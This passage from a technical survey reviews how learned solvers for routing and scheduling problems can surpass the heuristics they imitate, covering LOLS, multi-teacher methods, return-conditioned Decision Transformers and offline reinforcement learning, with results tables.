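LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), the algorithm of Chang and colleagues, lets the student finish some of the solutions itself. For each training instance and each decision $t$, it goes through these steps:

1. Roll in: the current student makes all the decisions before $t$.
2. Branch: the algorithm tries every action available at $t$.
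3. Roll out: for each action, the teacher finishes the solution with probability $\beta$, and otherwise the student finishes it.
4. Compare: the algorithm subtracts the lowest of the resulting costs from each of them, so the best action scores zero and every other action scores the extra cost it caused.
5. Train: the student updates on these differences from all the decisions of the instance.

The final solver picks one of the successive students at random for each instance. In the experiments, $\beta$ was 0.5. Trying every action takes a lot of computation. On a map with 500 cities, the steps above would require completing 124,750 tours for one training instance.

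Chang and colleagues compared the possible choices of who starts and who finishes:

| | Teacher finishes | Either finishes, at random | Student finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher starts | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Student starts | Not locally optimal (AggreVaTe) | Recommended (LOLS) | Reinforcement learning |

Letting the teacher start is unreliable, even when the learner can measure cost, because the student never trains on states off the teacher's path. In one of the paper's examples, a wrong first action adds no cost if the teacher finishes, because the teacher recovers from it. The student may therefore learn that action and then reach a state for which it has no training data.

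A solver is locally optimal if changing any single decision, and leaving the rest to the same solver, brings no improvement. The paper argues that a student can fail to reach local optimality when only the teacher finishes the solution. The numbers below follow the pattern of that argument. There are two decisions, and the student's input at the second does not show what it did at the first.

| First action | Second action | Cost |
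|---|---|---|
| a | c (the teacher's solution) | 1.0 |
| a | d | 0.9 |
| b | c | 1.1 |
| b | d | 0 |

The teacher always finishes with c, so under AggreVaTe a has a cost of 1.0 and b has a cost of 1.1, and the student learns to start with a. At the second decision it learns that d is better than c. Its final cost is 0.9, which beats the teacher but misses the solution with a cost of 0. Under LOLS with $\beta = 0.5$, the student finishes half the solutions. Once it has learned to choose d, the average cost is 0.95 for a and only 0.55 for b, so the student switches to b and reaches a cost of 0.

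### What LOLS guarantees

Let $Q_S(x,a)$ be the student's own cost-to-go, the expected cost if it takes action $a$ in state $x$ and then makes all the later decisions itself. Let $G_t$ be the most that the student could save by changing how it makes decision $t$ and nothing else:

$$G_t = J(\text{student}) - \min_{\pi \in \Pi}\mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim \text{student}}\,Q_S\big(x_t, \pi(x_t)\big),$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of solvers the student could become. Chang and colleagues prove that

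$$\beta\,\big[J(\text{student}) - J(\text{teacher})\big] + (1-\beta)\sum_{t=1}^{n} G_t \;\le\; n\,\delta_N,$$

where $\delta_N$ is the average training error per decision after $N$ instances. No $G_t$ can be negative. If $\delta_N$ is small, there are two possibilities. Either the student is about as good as the teacher and nearly locally optimal, or large savings remain and the student is already well ahead of the teacher. Suppose that $\beta = 0.5$ and $n\delta_N$ is 0.5 km. A student that could still save 5 km in total through single changes must then already produce tours at least 4 km shorter than the teacher's. The theorem makes no assumption about the teacher's quality.

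However, the error $\delta_N$ may not shrink to zero, even with unlimited data and a network that can represent anything. If the best action depends on whether the teacher or the student finishes, the student can still choose only one action, and the difference counts as error in the theorem.

Reaching local optimality can also take extremely long. Chang and colleagues consider solvers that make $n$ yes-or-no decisions and know only which decision they are at, so a string of $n$ bits describes each solver completely. A learning algorithm may flip one bit per update, and it knows the exact cost of every solver one flip away. Even so, it may have to pass through a long sequence of solvers, each with a lower cost than the last. With three decisions, the sequence may be 000, 001, 011, 111, 110. The number of updates can be on the order of $2^n$, which for 50 decisions is about a quadrillion.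 This worst case was built for the proof, and progress may still be fast on ordinary problems, but measured cost alone cannot guarantee a locally optimal student in reasonable time.

### The parsing test

Chang and colleagues tested these choices on dependency parsing, which links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. The parser reads from left to right and picks one of three actions at each step. Its score is the percentage of words it links correctly in newspaper sentences. The optimal teacher always picks an action that leads to the best dependency tree still possible. The suboptimal teacher acts correctly when the choice is obvious and otherwise takes an arbitrary legal action, while the bad teacher always acts arbitrarily.

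| Teacher | Teacher starts and finishes | Student starts, teacher finishes | LOLS | Student starts and finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.2 | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 83.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 68.7 | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

With an optimal teacher, LOLS does about as well as letting the teacher finish every time. With the suboptimal teacher, it scores 90.2, against 83.3 when the teacher both starts and finishes. With the bad teacher, the scores are 89.4 and 68.7. The last column uses no teacher, so its differences of up to 0.7 points roughly indicate the noise. Even with the bad teacher, LOLS is 1.9 points above that column, so the arbitrary completions seem to have helped a little.

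The paper does not give the teachers' scores, so the table compares training methods but does not directly show whether students surpassed their teachers. A parser that acts arbitrarily would surely score far below 89.4, but it is unclear whether the student surpassed the suboptimal teacher. The student also learned from information that the weaker teachers did not use, because the algorithm compared each completed parse with the correct tree. In routing, tour length provides similar guidance, and no one needs to know the best tour to measure it.

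### Learning from reward alone

If the student both starts and finishes each solution, training no longer involves the teacher and becomes reinforcement learning. The objective therefore doesn't limit the student to the teacher's level. The objective's minimum is the best solver that the network can represent, though training may stop far short of it.

One obstacle is poor exploration. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the extreme case, in which only a few states carry any reward. A student that never visits them has a gradient of exactly zero, however bad it is. Routing is less extreme because every tour has a length, but a similar effect occurs. The student at kilometre 5 drives to 0 with probability $p$, so its expected tour is $22 + 4p$ km. If a single network output $z$ sets $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the slope of the expected length with respect to $z$ is $4p(1-p)$. That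 is 0.36 at $p = 0.9$ and only 0.004 at $p = 0.999$, so the more certain the student is of the wrong move, the more slowly it learns. By contrast, when the student is trained on a correct label, the slope of the cross-entropy is $p$, which is steepest when the student is most wrong.

Noise makes this worse. At $p = 0.9$, there is a 35% chance that ten sampled tours all take the longer route. The tours then have the same length, so if the baseline is their average, the student learns nothing from them. In longer problems, the cost of a solution also combines the effects of many decisions. If a student makes 50 independent decisions, each with a 30% chance of an error that adds 1 to the cost, getting one particular decision right saves 1. The other 49 decisions give the total cost a standard deviation of about 3.2. LOLS removes part of this noise by comparing different actions from the same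 partial solution.

Even with exact gradients, a solver can also get stuck in a local optimum. For example, a heatmap solver for independent sets might include each node with its own probability, scoring 1 for each node chosen and losing 2 for each edge between chosen nodes. On a graph with one hub joined to five leaves, the solver may settle on the hub alone, because removing the hub or adding a leaf lowers the score, even though the five leaves together would score 5. Caramanis, Fotakis and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Solution-Samplers for Combinatorial Problems*, prove that solvers with independent probabilities have very poor local optima on Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. They also construct families of solvers, for Max-Cut and the TSP among others, that avoid such optima with a manageable number of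 parameters. But drawing a solution from those solvers may be computationally hard, and they think a similar guarantee for neural networks most likely cannot exist.

Some local optima do come with a guarantee. Scherrer and Geist (2013), in *Policy Search*, study problems in which each later step counts less by a factor $\gamma$. They show that

$$J(\text{student}) - J(\text{best}) \le \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{E}{1-\gamma} + \epsilon\right).$$

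Here $\epsilon$ measures how far the student is from an exact local optimum, and $E$ measures how far the available students fall short of one-step improvement. $C$ is the largest ratio of how often the best solver visits a state to how often training starts there. If the starting points cover every state and both $E$ and $\epsilon$ are zero, the local optimum is also global. The same bound holds with any other solver in place of the best one. If training starts from the partial solutions that a teacher passes through, $C$ is 1 for the comparison with that teacher, so the student should end up roughly as good as the teacher or better. A heuristic can therefore help a reward-driven student by supplying starting points, even without labels.

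### Improving on several imperfect teachers

Hussing, Kearns and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* that learning the best possible solver can be intractable even with a reliable tool for estimating costs. A more modest target is to follow, in each state, whichever teacher heuristic would finish from there at the lowest cost. This is never worse than sticking with the best teacher, because the solver switches only when another teacher has a lower expected remaining cost. It can also be much better. If one teacher is good on clustered maps and another on scattered ones, a solver that measures cost can learn which to follow on each map.

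Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020) point out in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* that if one teacher is best in every state, following the best teacher only reproduces it. Their algorithm, MAMBA, aims for a one-step improvement on the best teacher in each state. A setting $\lambda$ controls how many steps the student takes on its own before the algorithm estimates the rest from a teacher's expected result. At $\lambda = 0$ the method is one-step improvement, which needs little data but limits the gain, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is full reinforcement learning.

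The experiments used four simulated control tasks, with partly trained networks as teachers. On the simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart, a student with one teacher and $\lambda = 0$ clearly surpassed the teacher but did not reach the best possible score. It did better with $\lambda = 0.9$ and worst with $\lambda = 0.5$, so $\lambda$, which sets the balance between the two kinds of learning, needs tuning. Adding strictly weaker teachers also helped, though less on the harder tasks, where the student had to estimate every teacher's results from the same limited number of runs.

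Later algorithms address that problem. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) describes MAPS, which chooses which teacher to learn about next. Hussing and colleagues' MaxIteration builds its solver one decision at a time. It runs the solver built so far, estimates how each teacher would do from the states that solver reaches, and picks the most promising teacher for the next decision. The proof requires only that the program can estimate the teachers' results accurately. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the combined solver always did at least as well as its teachers, and in several cases much better.

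All these methods still rely on a teacher in states where every teacher is poor. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds the student to the list of teachers. Its algorithm, RPI, imitates a teacher only in states where that teacher does better than the student, and learns from reward elsewhere. The standard the student has to beat rises as the student improves. RPI outperformed earlier methods, including MAMBA, on eight simulated control tasks.

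### Implicit imitation

In 2025 Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis built a method that combines imitation with a reward signal. Their student sees only the sequence of states that the teachers passed through, not the actions they took. It guesses each action by finding the most similar transition in its own experience. It then trains on a weighted sum of two losses, one from its own experience and one from the teachers':

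$$L = \Phi\,L_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\Phi)\,L_{\text{own}}.$$

The weight $\Phi$ is high when the teacher's action looks better than the student's own, the student has trained enough on similar states to judge, and the guess about the action is reliable.

The tests used five simplified Atari games, with ten runs of 5 million steps each. In four games, the method scored 24–130% higher than DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It scored about the same as DQN in the fifth, Freeway, which DQN already learns easily. In Space Invaders, the teachers scored 95, while the student scored 115 with 15,000 recorded transitions, 170 with 30,000 and 186 with 100,000. The weight on the teachers rose for the first 1.5 million steps, stayed high for another million and then fell to nearly zero, so by the end the student was learning almost entirely from its own experience. The student also scored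 well above all the imitation-only methods in the three games where Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis tested them.

The teachers were DQN agents whose training was deliberately stopped while they could still improve, so any student that learns from reward would be expected to surpass them. The lead over DQN is more informative because it shows that even mediocre demonstrations can speed up reward-driven learning.

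Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also tested students that could not make the same moves as their teachers. An extended version of their method looks for a sequence of the student's own moves that rejoins the teacher's path. In a maze where teacher and student shared only some of their moves, it found the optimal route after 43,000 steps, compared with 121,000 for DQN. Learned solvers often face a similar mismatch, since LKH improves whole tours by exchanging legs, while a constructive solver adds one city at a time. But the method must search its records for matching states, and for some problems its users must define by hand what makes two states similar. There is no obvious way to measure the similarity of two half-finished tours on different maps.

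## Experiments that train on heuristics of different quality

A solver that imitates a heuristic and decodes greedily can average out the heuristic's random errors, but it reproduces the systematic ones. Real heuristics make both kinds of error in unknown proportions. Researchers can find out how much this matters by training the same network on solutions from several heuristics and comparing each trained network with the heuristic that labelled its data.

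### Pointer Networks

Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly made an early comparison of this kind in *Pointer Networks* (2015). Their solver builds a tour by pointing to one of the input cities at each step, so the same network can handle maps with different numbers of cities. They trained it on a million maps, with cities placed at random in a unit square. An exact algorithm supplied the labels for maps of up to 20 cities, but it was too slow for 50, so heuristics labelled those maps. The weakest heuristic was a program they call A1. The best, A3, was an implementation of Christofides's algorithm, which guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one.

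| Source of the 50-city labels | Teacher's average tour | Student's average tour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6.46 | 6.42 | 0.6% shorter |
| A3 | 5.79 | 6.09 | 5.2% longer |

Only the student of A1 produced shorter tours than its teacher; the student of A3 did not. Optimal tours on 50-city maps of the same kind average 5.69, according to *Offline Decision Transformers for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Ohigashi and Hamada, 2026), so A1's tours were about 14% too long and its student's about 13%. Vinyals and colleagues report one network per teacher and no measure of spread, so the student's 0.04 advantage over A1 might have disappeared in a second training run. The choice of labels made a much larger difference, since the tours from A3's student were 0.33 shorter than those from A1's student.

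The students also had some help from their decoder, beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial tours, extends each by one city, and again keeps the most probable. It never measures a tour's length, so it could not pick the shortest candidate. But it uses more computation than greedy decoding, so the win over A1 does not strictly pass the greedy test. Vinyals and colleagues also restricted the beam to valid tours. Without that rule, the network failed to produce any valid tour for at least 10% of maps with more than 20 cities.

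Optimal labels did not help when the training maps were smaller than the test maps. A network trained on optimal tours of 5 to 20 cities produced tours with an average length of 7.66 on 50-city maps, far worse than the network trained on A1's tours.

### Asking for a good result

Plain imitation ignores how good each label is. Return conditioning uses that information without changing the basic method of training. The best-known version is the Decision Transformer, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2021. During training, the network learns to predict each action from the situation and the final result of the recorded run (its "return", which for a tour is minus the tour's length). At solving time, the user specifies a good result, and the network predicts actions to match. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 points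 on a set of simulated walking tasks, against 47.7 for plain imitation.

Bayes' rule shows what the method would do with unlimited data. If the teacher takes action $a$ in state $x$ with probability $q(a \mid x)$, and $R$ is the requested return, the ideal student's probabilities are

$$p(a \mid x, R) = \frac{q(a \mid x)\,q(R \mid x, a)}{\sum_{a'} q(a' \mid x)\,q(R \mid x, a')}.$$

A return-conditioned student learns the teacher's action probabilities, reweighted by how often each action led to the requested result. Suppose a teacher on the four-house road has reached kilometre 5. Nine times in ten it drives to 0, for a 26 km tour, and otherwise it drives to 11, for a 22 km tour. A plain copy of the teacher, decoded greedily, always drives to 0. A student asked for 22 km always drives to 11, because the teacher did so in every recorded 22 km tour. Return conditioning can therefore correct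 a mistake that the teacher usually makes, but only if the teacher sometimes avoids it, so that the records include the better choice.

The formula also shows why an impossible request is risky. No tour of the four houses is 20 km long, so a request for 20 km makes both the numerator and the denominator zero. The data doesn't determine an answer, so the network has to extrapolate.

Ohigashi and Hamada, of Panasonic Connect, had to solve this problem for the TSP, because the shortest possible tour has a different length on every map. Their network predicts a suitable return for each map and updates it as the tour grows. It learns to do so through expectile regression, which minimises

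$$L_\alpha(\hat R, \tilde R) = \big|\alpha - \mathbf{1}(\hat R < \tilde R)\big|\,(\hat R - \tilde R)^2.$$

Here $\hat R$ is the return of the label, $\tilde R$ is the predicted return, and $\mathbf{1}(\hat R < \tilde R)$ is 1 if the label's return is lower than predicted and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss is ordinary squared error up to a constant factor. The main experiments use $\alpha = 0.99$, which penalises a prediction that is too low 99 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount.

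If labels of 22 and 26 km are equally likely and the network's input does not distinguish them, the network minimises the loss by predicting 24 km at $\alpha = 0.5$, 23.2 km at $\alpha = 0.7$ and 22.04 km at $\alpha = 0.99$. The last setting gives the network a goal close to the best result that the teacher gets in similar situations. The full training objective is the cross-entropy of the next city plus half the expectile loss.

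### Four teachers for the travelling salesman problem

Ohigashi and Hamada trained separate students on four heuristics: nearest neighbour, farthest insertion, nearest insertion and simulated annealing. Nearest insertion works like farthest insertion but always adds the city closest to the current tour. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a complete tour. At first it accepts many changes that make the tour longer, which helps it escape poor arrangements, but it accepts fewer of them as it goes on.

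For each of three sizes, the experiment used one million training maps and 10,000 test maps with known optimal tours. The plain imitator was the same network with the return set to zero in training and testing, so the return carried no information. The table gives average optimality gaps in per cent.

| Teacher | Cities | Teacher's gap | Plain imitation | Return-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
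| Nearest neighbour | 20 | 17.24 | 17.28 | 16.73 |
| | 50 | 22.73 | 22.74 | 22.60 |
| | 100 | 24.81 | 24.75 | 24.76 |
| Nearest insertion | 20 | 13.24 | 12.26 | 6.43 |
| | 50 | 19.12 | 18.20 | 14.98 |
| | 100 | 21.77 | 22.00 | 19.84 |
| Farthest insertion | 20 | 2.36 | 1.85 | 1.30 |
| | 50 | 5.62 | 3.70 | 3.14 |
| | 100 | 7.62 | 5.22 | 4.73 |
| Simulated annealing | 20 | 1.51 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| | 50 | 4.41 | 2.93 | 2.39 |
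| | 100 | 12.36 | 10.31 | 6.07 |

The return-conditioned student had a lower average gap than its teacher in all twelve cases, and the plain imitator did in nine. The paper describes no search at solving time, so these students appear to pass the greedy test. The plain imitator's results matter most for the ceiling argument because it was given no information about tour length. With farthest insertion at 100 cities, its gap was 2.40 points lower than its teacher's, compared with 2.89 points lower for the return-conditioned student. With simulated annealing at that size, the improvements were 2.05 and 6.29 points. With nearest insertion, the plain imitator was slightly worse than its teacher, so the return-conditioned student's whole gain came from conditioning.

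Nearest neighbour was the only one of the four heuristics that its students barely improved on, even though its tours were the worst. Ohigashi and Hamada attribute this to the lack of variety in its actions. Bayes' rule supports this explanation, because requesting a particular result only reweights the teacher's possible next moves, and nearest neighbour has just one for any given map and partial tour.

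The paper also gives the standard deviation of each gap across maps, for example 2.12 points for the return-conditioned student of farthest insertion at 100 cities. With 10,000 maps, the average gap is accurate to about 0.02 points. The deviations do not measure how much the average would change if the network were retrained from a different random start. That uncertainty is unlikely to overturn a gain of 6 points, but it could easily account for the differences of about 0.05 points between nearest neighbour and its students at 100 cities.

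All four teachers are also much weaker than the best solvers. The best teacher has a gap of 7.62% at 100 cities, where LKH usually finds the optimal tour. The network took 1.10 seconds per 100-city map on a graphics card, longer than Concorde needed for the 383 Korean mountains. Simulated annealing ran for five million iterations at both 50 and 100 cities, which may explain why its gap nearly tripled at 100. A longer run would have produced shorter tours for the student to beat.

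### How the requested length changes the result

Ohigashi and Hamada tested several ways of choosing which return to request. The simplest was to request zero, which corresponds to a tour of zero length. The original Decision Transformer experiments also used a fixed high target. The table shows the optimality gaps at 50 cities.

| Teacher | Request: zero length | Request: average length of the labels | Predicted, $\alpha=0.5$ | Predicted, $\alpha=0.7$ | Predicted, $\alpha=0.99$ |
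|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 213.67 | 22.71 | 22.69 | 22.66 | 22.60 |
| Nearest insertion | 159.85 | 18.15 | 18.04 | 17.69 | 14.98 |
| Farthest insertion | 102.97 | 4.16 | 3.93 | 3.75 | 3.14 |
| Simulated annealing | 258.96 | 3.45 | 3.17 | 2.90 | 2.39 |

When asked for a tour of zero length, every student produced poor tours, with gaps of 68–259% across the 20-city and 50-city maps. The nearest-neighbour student's results show that extrapolation caused the failure. An ideal student of nearest neighbour would ignore the requested length, because the closest city is the same regardless. But training did not teach the real network to ignore requests it had never seen, and its tours became more than three times as long as optimal.

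Requesting the average length was safer but could still do harm. At 20 cities, the model trained on farthest insertion then had a gap of 3.33%, against 2.36% for the heuristic itself, and the model trained on simulated annealing had a gap of 2.52%, against 1.51%. Optimal tour lengths vary more at this size, with a standard deviation of about 8% of the average, compared with 4% at 50 cities. The same requested length is therefore impossibly short on some maps and longer than necessary on others.

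However, students could benefit from some requests for impossibly short tours. Ohigashi and Hamada also tried subtracting a constant from every predicted length. With nearest insertion as the teacher at 50 cities, subtracting 2.00 reduced the gap from 14.98% to 10.40%. The teacher's tours averaged 6.78 and the optimal ones 5.69, so the average request was below the optimal length unless the predictions were much longer than the teacher's own tours. A moderately unrealistic request apparently still steered the student towards shorter tours, while a request for zero was too far from anything in the training data. The gains were smaller with better teachers. With farthest insertion at 100 cities, for example, the gap fell only from 4.73% to 4.51%. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the constant that worked best on the test maps.

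### Recombination or smoothing

At 100 cities, simulated annealing gave the largest improvement. Ohigashi and Hamada suggest that its randomness produces diverse tours, and that the student can combine their good segments. They did not test this explanation, and two features of the experiment make it hard to accept as complete.

A student can directly recombine recorded solutions only where they pass through the same state, which in the TSP includes the map. The million training maps are random, and each apparently came with one tour per teacher, so virtually no two labels share a state. The student can therefore apply what it learned on one map only to maps that look similar.

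The other is that farthest insertion, which is not random as annealing is, gave the plain imitator an equally large gain. Smoothing is a simpler explanation. Farthest insertion does not add cities in the order of the tour, so two neighbours in an early loop may end up far apart in the final tour. A constructive student would have to simulate the whole process to predict the next city exactly. A small network cannot do that, so it learns which continuation is most common in similar situations. If sensible connections recur from map to map while awkward detours vary, greedy decoding keeps the connections and drops the detours.

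Smoothing cannot explain all the results either. Nearest insertion builds its tours in much the same way, yet a model trained by plain imitation of it did no better than the heuristic itself at 100 cities. Perhaps the heuristic's mistakes are more regular and so easier to copy. A direct test would be to train one student on a single annealing tour per map and another on several per map. If recombination matters, the second student should gain more from conditioning, even when both are trained on the same total number of labels.

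### A conveyor system in which random teachers failed

In *Multi-Agent Decision Transformers for Dynamic Dispatching in Material Handling Systems*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on random heuristics did poorly in a simulated warehouse, which suggests that variety in the labels is not enough. Pallets arrive at four points on a conveyor belt, and a dispatcher must send each to one of 20 storage points. The simulator reproduces a real system, and the aim is to move as many goods as possible in an hour. For each heuristic, the researchers recorded 4,000 simulated hours and trained a separate Decision Transformer for each arrival point. The table gives the median number of items moved.

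| Teacher | Chooses at random? | Teacher's result | Student's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any storage point | Yes | 4,349 | 3,142 |
| Any storage point in the same loop | Yes | 4,150 | 2,777 |
| Least busy point in the same loop | No | 3,765 | 2,214 |
| "Medium" expert rule | No | 4,180 | 4,432 |
| "High" expert rule | No | 4,552 | 4,599 |
| Network trained by reinforcement learning | Yes | 4,642 | 2,121 |

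The student beat the medium rule by 6% and the high rule by 1%. It did far worse than all three random teachers, including the best teacher in the study. Lee and colleagues conclude that the data must come from a heuristic that is both deterministic and good enough. The results fit the first condition, but the evidence for the second is weak because it comes from a single poor deterministic rule, which may have been hard to copy for other reasons.

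Randomness may serve a different purpose here than in simulated annealing. A dispatcher that picks storage points at random spreads the pallets evenly. A student that always takes its most probable action could send one pallet after another to the same point, where the queue holds only eight pallets. The rest would circle on the belt and block it. On the TSP, by contrast, random choice has no value in itself, so a student loses nothing by always making the most common choice.

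It is also unclear whether return conditioning contributed to the two successes. The students' throughput showed no clear relation to the throughput the researchers requested, and the study has no plain imitator for comparison.

### Schedules that record the cost of every step

Variety did help in a scheduling experiment where the learner had more information about solution quality. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) studied the flexible job shop, where each job is a fixed sequence of operations, each operation can run on any of several machines, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. They trained learners on four sets of schedules: those from 16 combinations of simple dispatching rules, those from a genetic algorithm (which repeatedly recombines and mutates good schedules), both of these sets together, and those from a program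 that picked every action at random.

They compared plain imitation with their own method, CDQAC, a form of offline reinforcement learning that trains only on recorded schedules. CDQAC estimates the total delay resulting from each recorded action by adding the delay the action caused to the estimated delay from the next state. Because these estimates pass backwards from state to state, the method can join a good beginning from one schedule to a good ending from another. It also penalizes actions that are not in the records. The table gives average optimality gaps with greedy decoding.

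| Training schedules | Reference for the teacher | Plain imitation | CDQAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 14.13 | 29.13 | 12.34 |
| Genetic algorithm | 6.74 | 13.91 | 13.06 |
| Both | 6.74 | 22.37 | 11.31 |
| Random | 28.16 | 21.85 | 10.68 |

Plain imitation did worst with the dispatching rules, but the comparison is harsh because the reference is the best of the 16 rule combinations, while the imitator copied all of them, including some that choose the slowest machine by design. On average, the schedules it copied were no better than random ones. The genetic algorithm provided the best labels, but the imitator's gap was still twice the algorithm's.

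CDQAC did best when trained on the random schedules. Van Remmerden and colleagues describe the 28.16% gap for those schedules as the random program's best result, but it looks more like the average for one random schedule, because a plain imitator of random schedules reached 13.15% when it could sample 100 schedules and keep the best. Either way, CDQAC's 10.68% is a large improvement. When run greedily, CDQAC did not beat the genetic algorithm. With 100 samples, the version trained on the genetic algorithm's schedules had a gap of 6.43%, against 6.74% for the genetic algorithm itself, but that result includes search.

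The researchers attribute the success of random data to coverage. The random schedules contained 7.7 times as many distinct state-action pairs as the schedules from the rules. Across eight training sets, wider coverage correlated with smaller gaps (rank correlation −0.95), while the average quality of the schedules had no significant relation to the gap. When the researchers replaced 10% of the dispatching rules' choices with random ones, CDQAC's gap fell from 12.34% to 10.97%. That training set also had 100 schedules per instance instead of 16, so the random choices may not explain the whole improvement. In another test, the researchers revealed the cost only at the end of each schedule, as in the TSP study. The random data then lost its advantage, and the genetic algorithm's schedules gave the best results.

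Van Remmerden and colleagues trained each student four times, which also gives some indication of how much results might vary in the TSP experiments, where models were trained only once. The standard deviation between runs was 3.2 points for the student that imitated the dispatching rules and 0.6 points for the one that imitated the genetic algorithm.

### People as teachers

People can also supply labels. For *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 20 million tours from 1,107 participants in an online game. The 150,000 maps had 10 to 24 cities, and participants had two seconds per city. Their tours were on average 6.2% longer than optimal with 10 cities and 11.0% longer with 24. Each map had about 139 tours, and the shortest was nearly always optimal or very close to it, averaging 0.3%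 longer than optimal with 24 cities.

The researchers trained one pointer network on human tours, another on optimal tours, and two more with reinforcement learning. They wanted to know which network behaves most like a person, so their main table reports similarity to human tours instead of tour length. The optimality gap of the network trained on human tours appears only in a chart that compares it with other models. The study therefore does not establish that this network found shorter tours than the people whose tours it was trained on.

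The likeness scores suggest that the student had a good chance of surpassing the people it learned from. Two people's tours of the same map shared 50% of their legs on average, while an optimal tour shared 58% of its legs with a human one. People therefore seem to depart from the best tour in different places, and a model that copies them can average out errors of that kind. The student's own scores are consistent with this. A single sampled tour shared 45% of its legs with human tours, while the tour from beam search shared 57.5%, more than another person's tour did.

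Some errors remained after this averaging. Compared with optimal tours, the student's beam-search tours followed the outer boundary of the map less closely and left more room for 2-opt improvements. Many people may make these errors, or the network may have added them. To find out which, Yan and colleagues would need to compare the student's tour lengths with the participants' and with the length of a tour built from the legs that most participants chose.

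### The effect of a better teacher

In the TSP experiments that report lengths, better labels consistently produced better students. In Ohigashi and Hamada's experiments, the students ranked in the same order as their teachers at all three sizes. At 100 cities, switching from nearest-insertion to farthest-insertion labels cut the plain imitator's gap from 22.00% to 5.22%, a far larger improvement than return conditioning gave with any teacher. A student sometimes beat the next-best teacher. For example, the student of simulated annealing had a gap of 6.07%, compared with 7.62% for farthest insertion. No student of nearest neighbour or nearest insertion came close to the two stronger heuristics.

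A poor teacher was not necessarily easy to surpass. At 100 cities, the return-conditioned students removed about half of simulated annealing's gap and 38% of farthest insertion's, but only 9% of nearest insertion's and almost none of nearest neighbour's. In the scheduling experiment, better labels went with better students except when the learner was given the cost of each step.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of teacher quality, because the heuristics also differ in how they build solutions, how random they are and how regular their mistakes are. A cleaner experiment would weaken one heuristic to several degrees, for example by stopping simulated annealing after different numbers of iterations, and train several students on each version's solutions. It would also need much stronger teachers. The best heuristic tours used as labels in these TSP experiments were about 1.5% longer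 than optimal, so the results don't show whether a student can improve on a solver such as LKH, whose remaining errors are far smaller and perhaps harder to average out.

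## Direct comparisons of imitation and reward-driven training

The experiments with heuristic labels changed the teacher and mostly kept the training method fixed. Other researchers have varied the training method instead. They trained one network on labels and a similar one on measured cost, then compared the solutions.

### The early case for reward

*Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (Bello, Pham and colleagues, 2016) gives three reasons to train without labels. First, the performance of a model trained on labels depends on their quality. Second, good labels are hard to get, and for a new problem they may be impossible to get. Third, users want a good solution rather than a copy of another algorithm's answer.

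"Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning" took the pointer network, which Vinyals and colleagues had trained by imitation, and trained it with REINFORCE to minimise tour length. This method makes a tour more probable if it is shorter than a baseline and less probable if it is longer. The baseline came from a second network, the critic, which predicts how long the pointer network's tour will be on a given map. A running average of recent tour lengths is a simpler baseline, but it is the same for every map. If a map's cities are unusually spread out, even its optimal tour can be longer than that average, and training then makes the optimal tour less probable. The table gives average tour lengths.

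| Cities | Imitation | Reward, greedy | Reward, best of 1.28 million samples | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.88 | 3.89 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| 50 | 6.09 | 5.95 | 5.70 | 5.68 |
| 100 | 10.81 | 8.30 | 7.88 | 7.77 |

The 50-city imitation result comes from Vinyals and colleagues, whose network learned from the heuristic A3, which itself averaged 5.79. The reward-trained network beat the imitation-trained one, but it beat A3 only with search at solving time, not when run greedily. The best of 1,280 samples averaged 5.77 and took 3.4 seconds per map, and the 5.70 in the table took about 18 minutes, whereas Concorde found the optimal tour in 0.05 seconds. Bello and colleagues report that their network comfortably surpassed Christofides's algorithm, but their version averaged 6.62. A3 was probably so much better because it combined Christofides's algorithm with 2-opt, as its listing in *Pointer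 Networks* indicates.

Bello and colleagues trained the 100-city imitator themselves on a million optimal tours, but its tours were 39% longer than optimal. They suspected that optimal tours have subtle features that a network cannot work out from the labels alone.

Training on measured cost can also work without a training set. In what the paper calls active search, a network starts untrained and learns only from the map it has to solve. Its tours averaged 5.87 at 50 cities and 8.19 at 100, shorter than the greedy tours of the network trained on many maps, but it took 7 and 25 hours per map, respectively. Imitation cannot work this way, because it would need the solution to the map as a label.

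Reward-driven learning had a clearer advantage on the knapsack problem. The task is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, and the usual simple heuristic takes the items with the most value per unit of weight first. With 200 items, the heuristic's selections were worth 3.5% less than the optimum, while the network's greedy selections were worth 0.6% less.

### The same network trained both ways

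Joshi, Laurent and Bresson (2019) ran a more controlled comparison in *On Learning Paradigms for the Travelling Salesman Problem*. They trained two copies of a 706,608-parameter constructive solver, one on optimal tours and one on tour length. Both copies used the same learning rate and processed the same number of maps. The table gives average optimality gaps in per cent on maps of the size used in training. Sampling and beam search each considered 1,280 tours.

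| Cities | Decoding | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Greedy | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 50 | Greedy | 4.56 | 2.05 |
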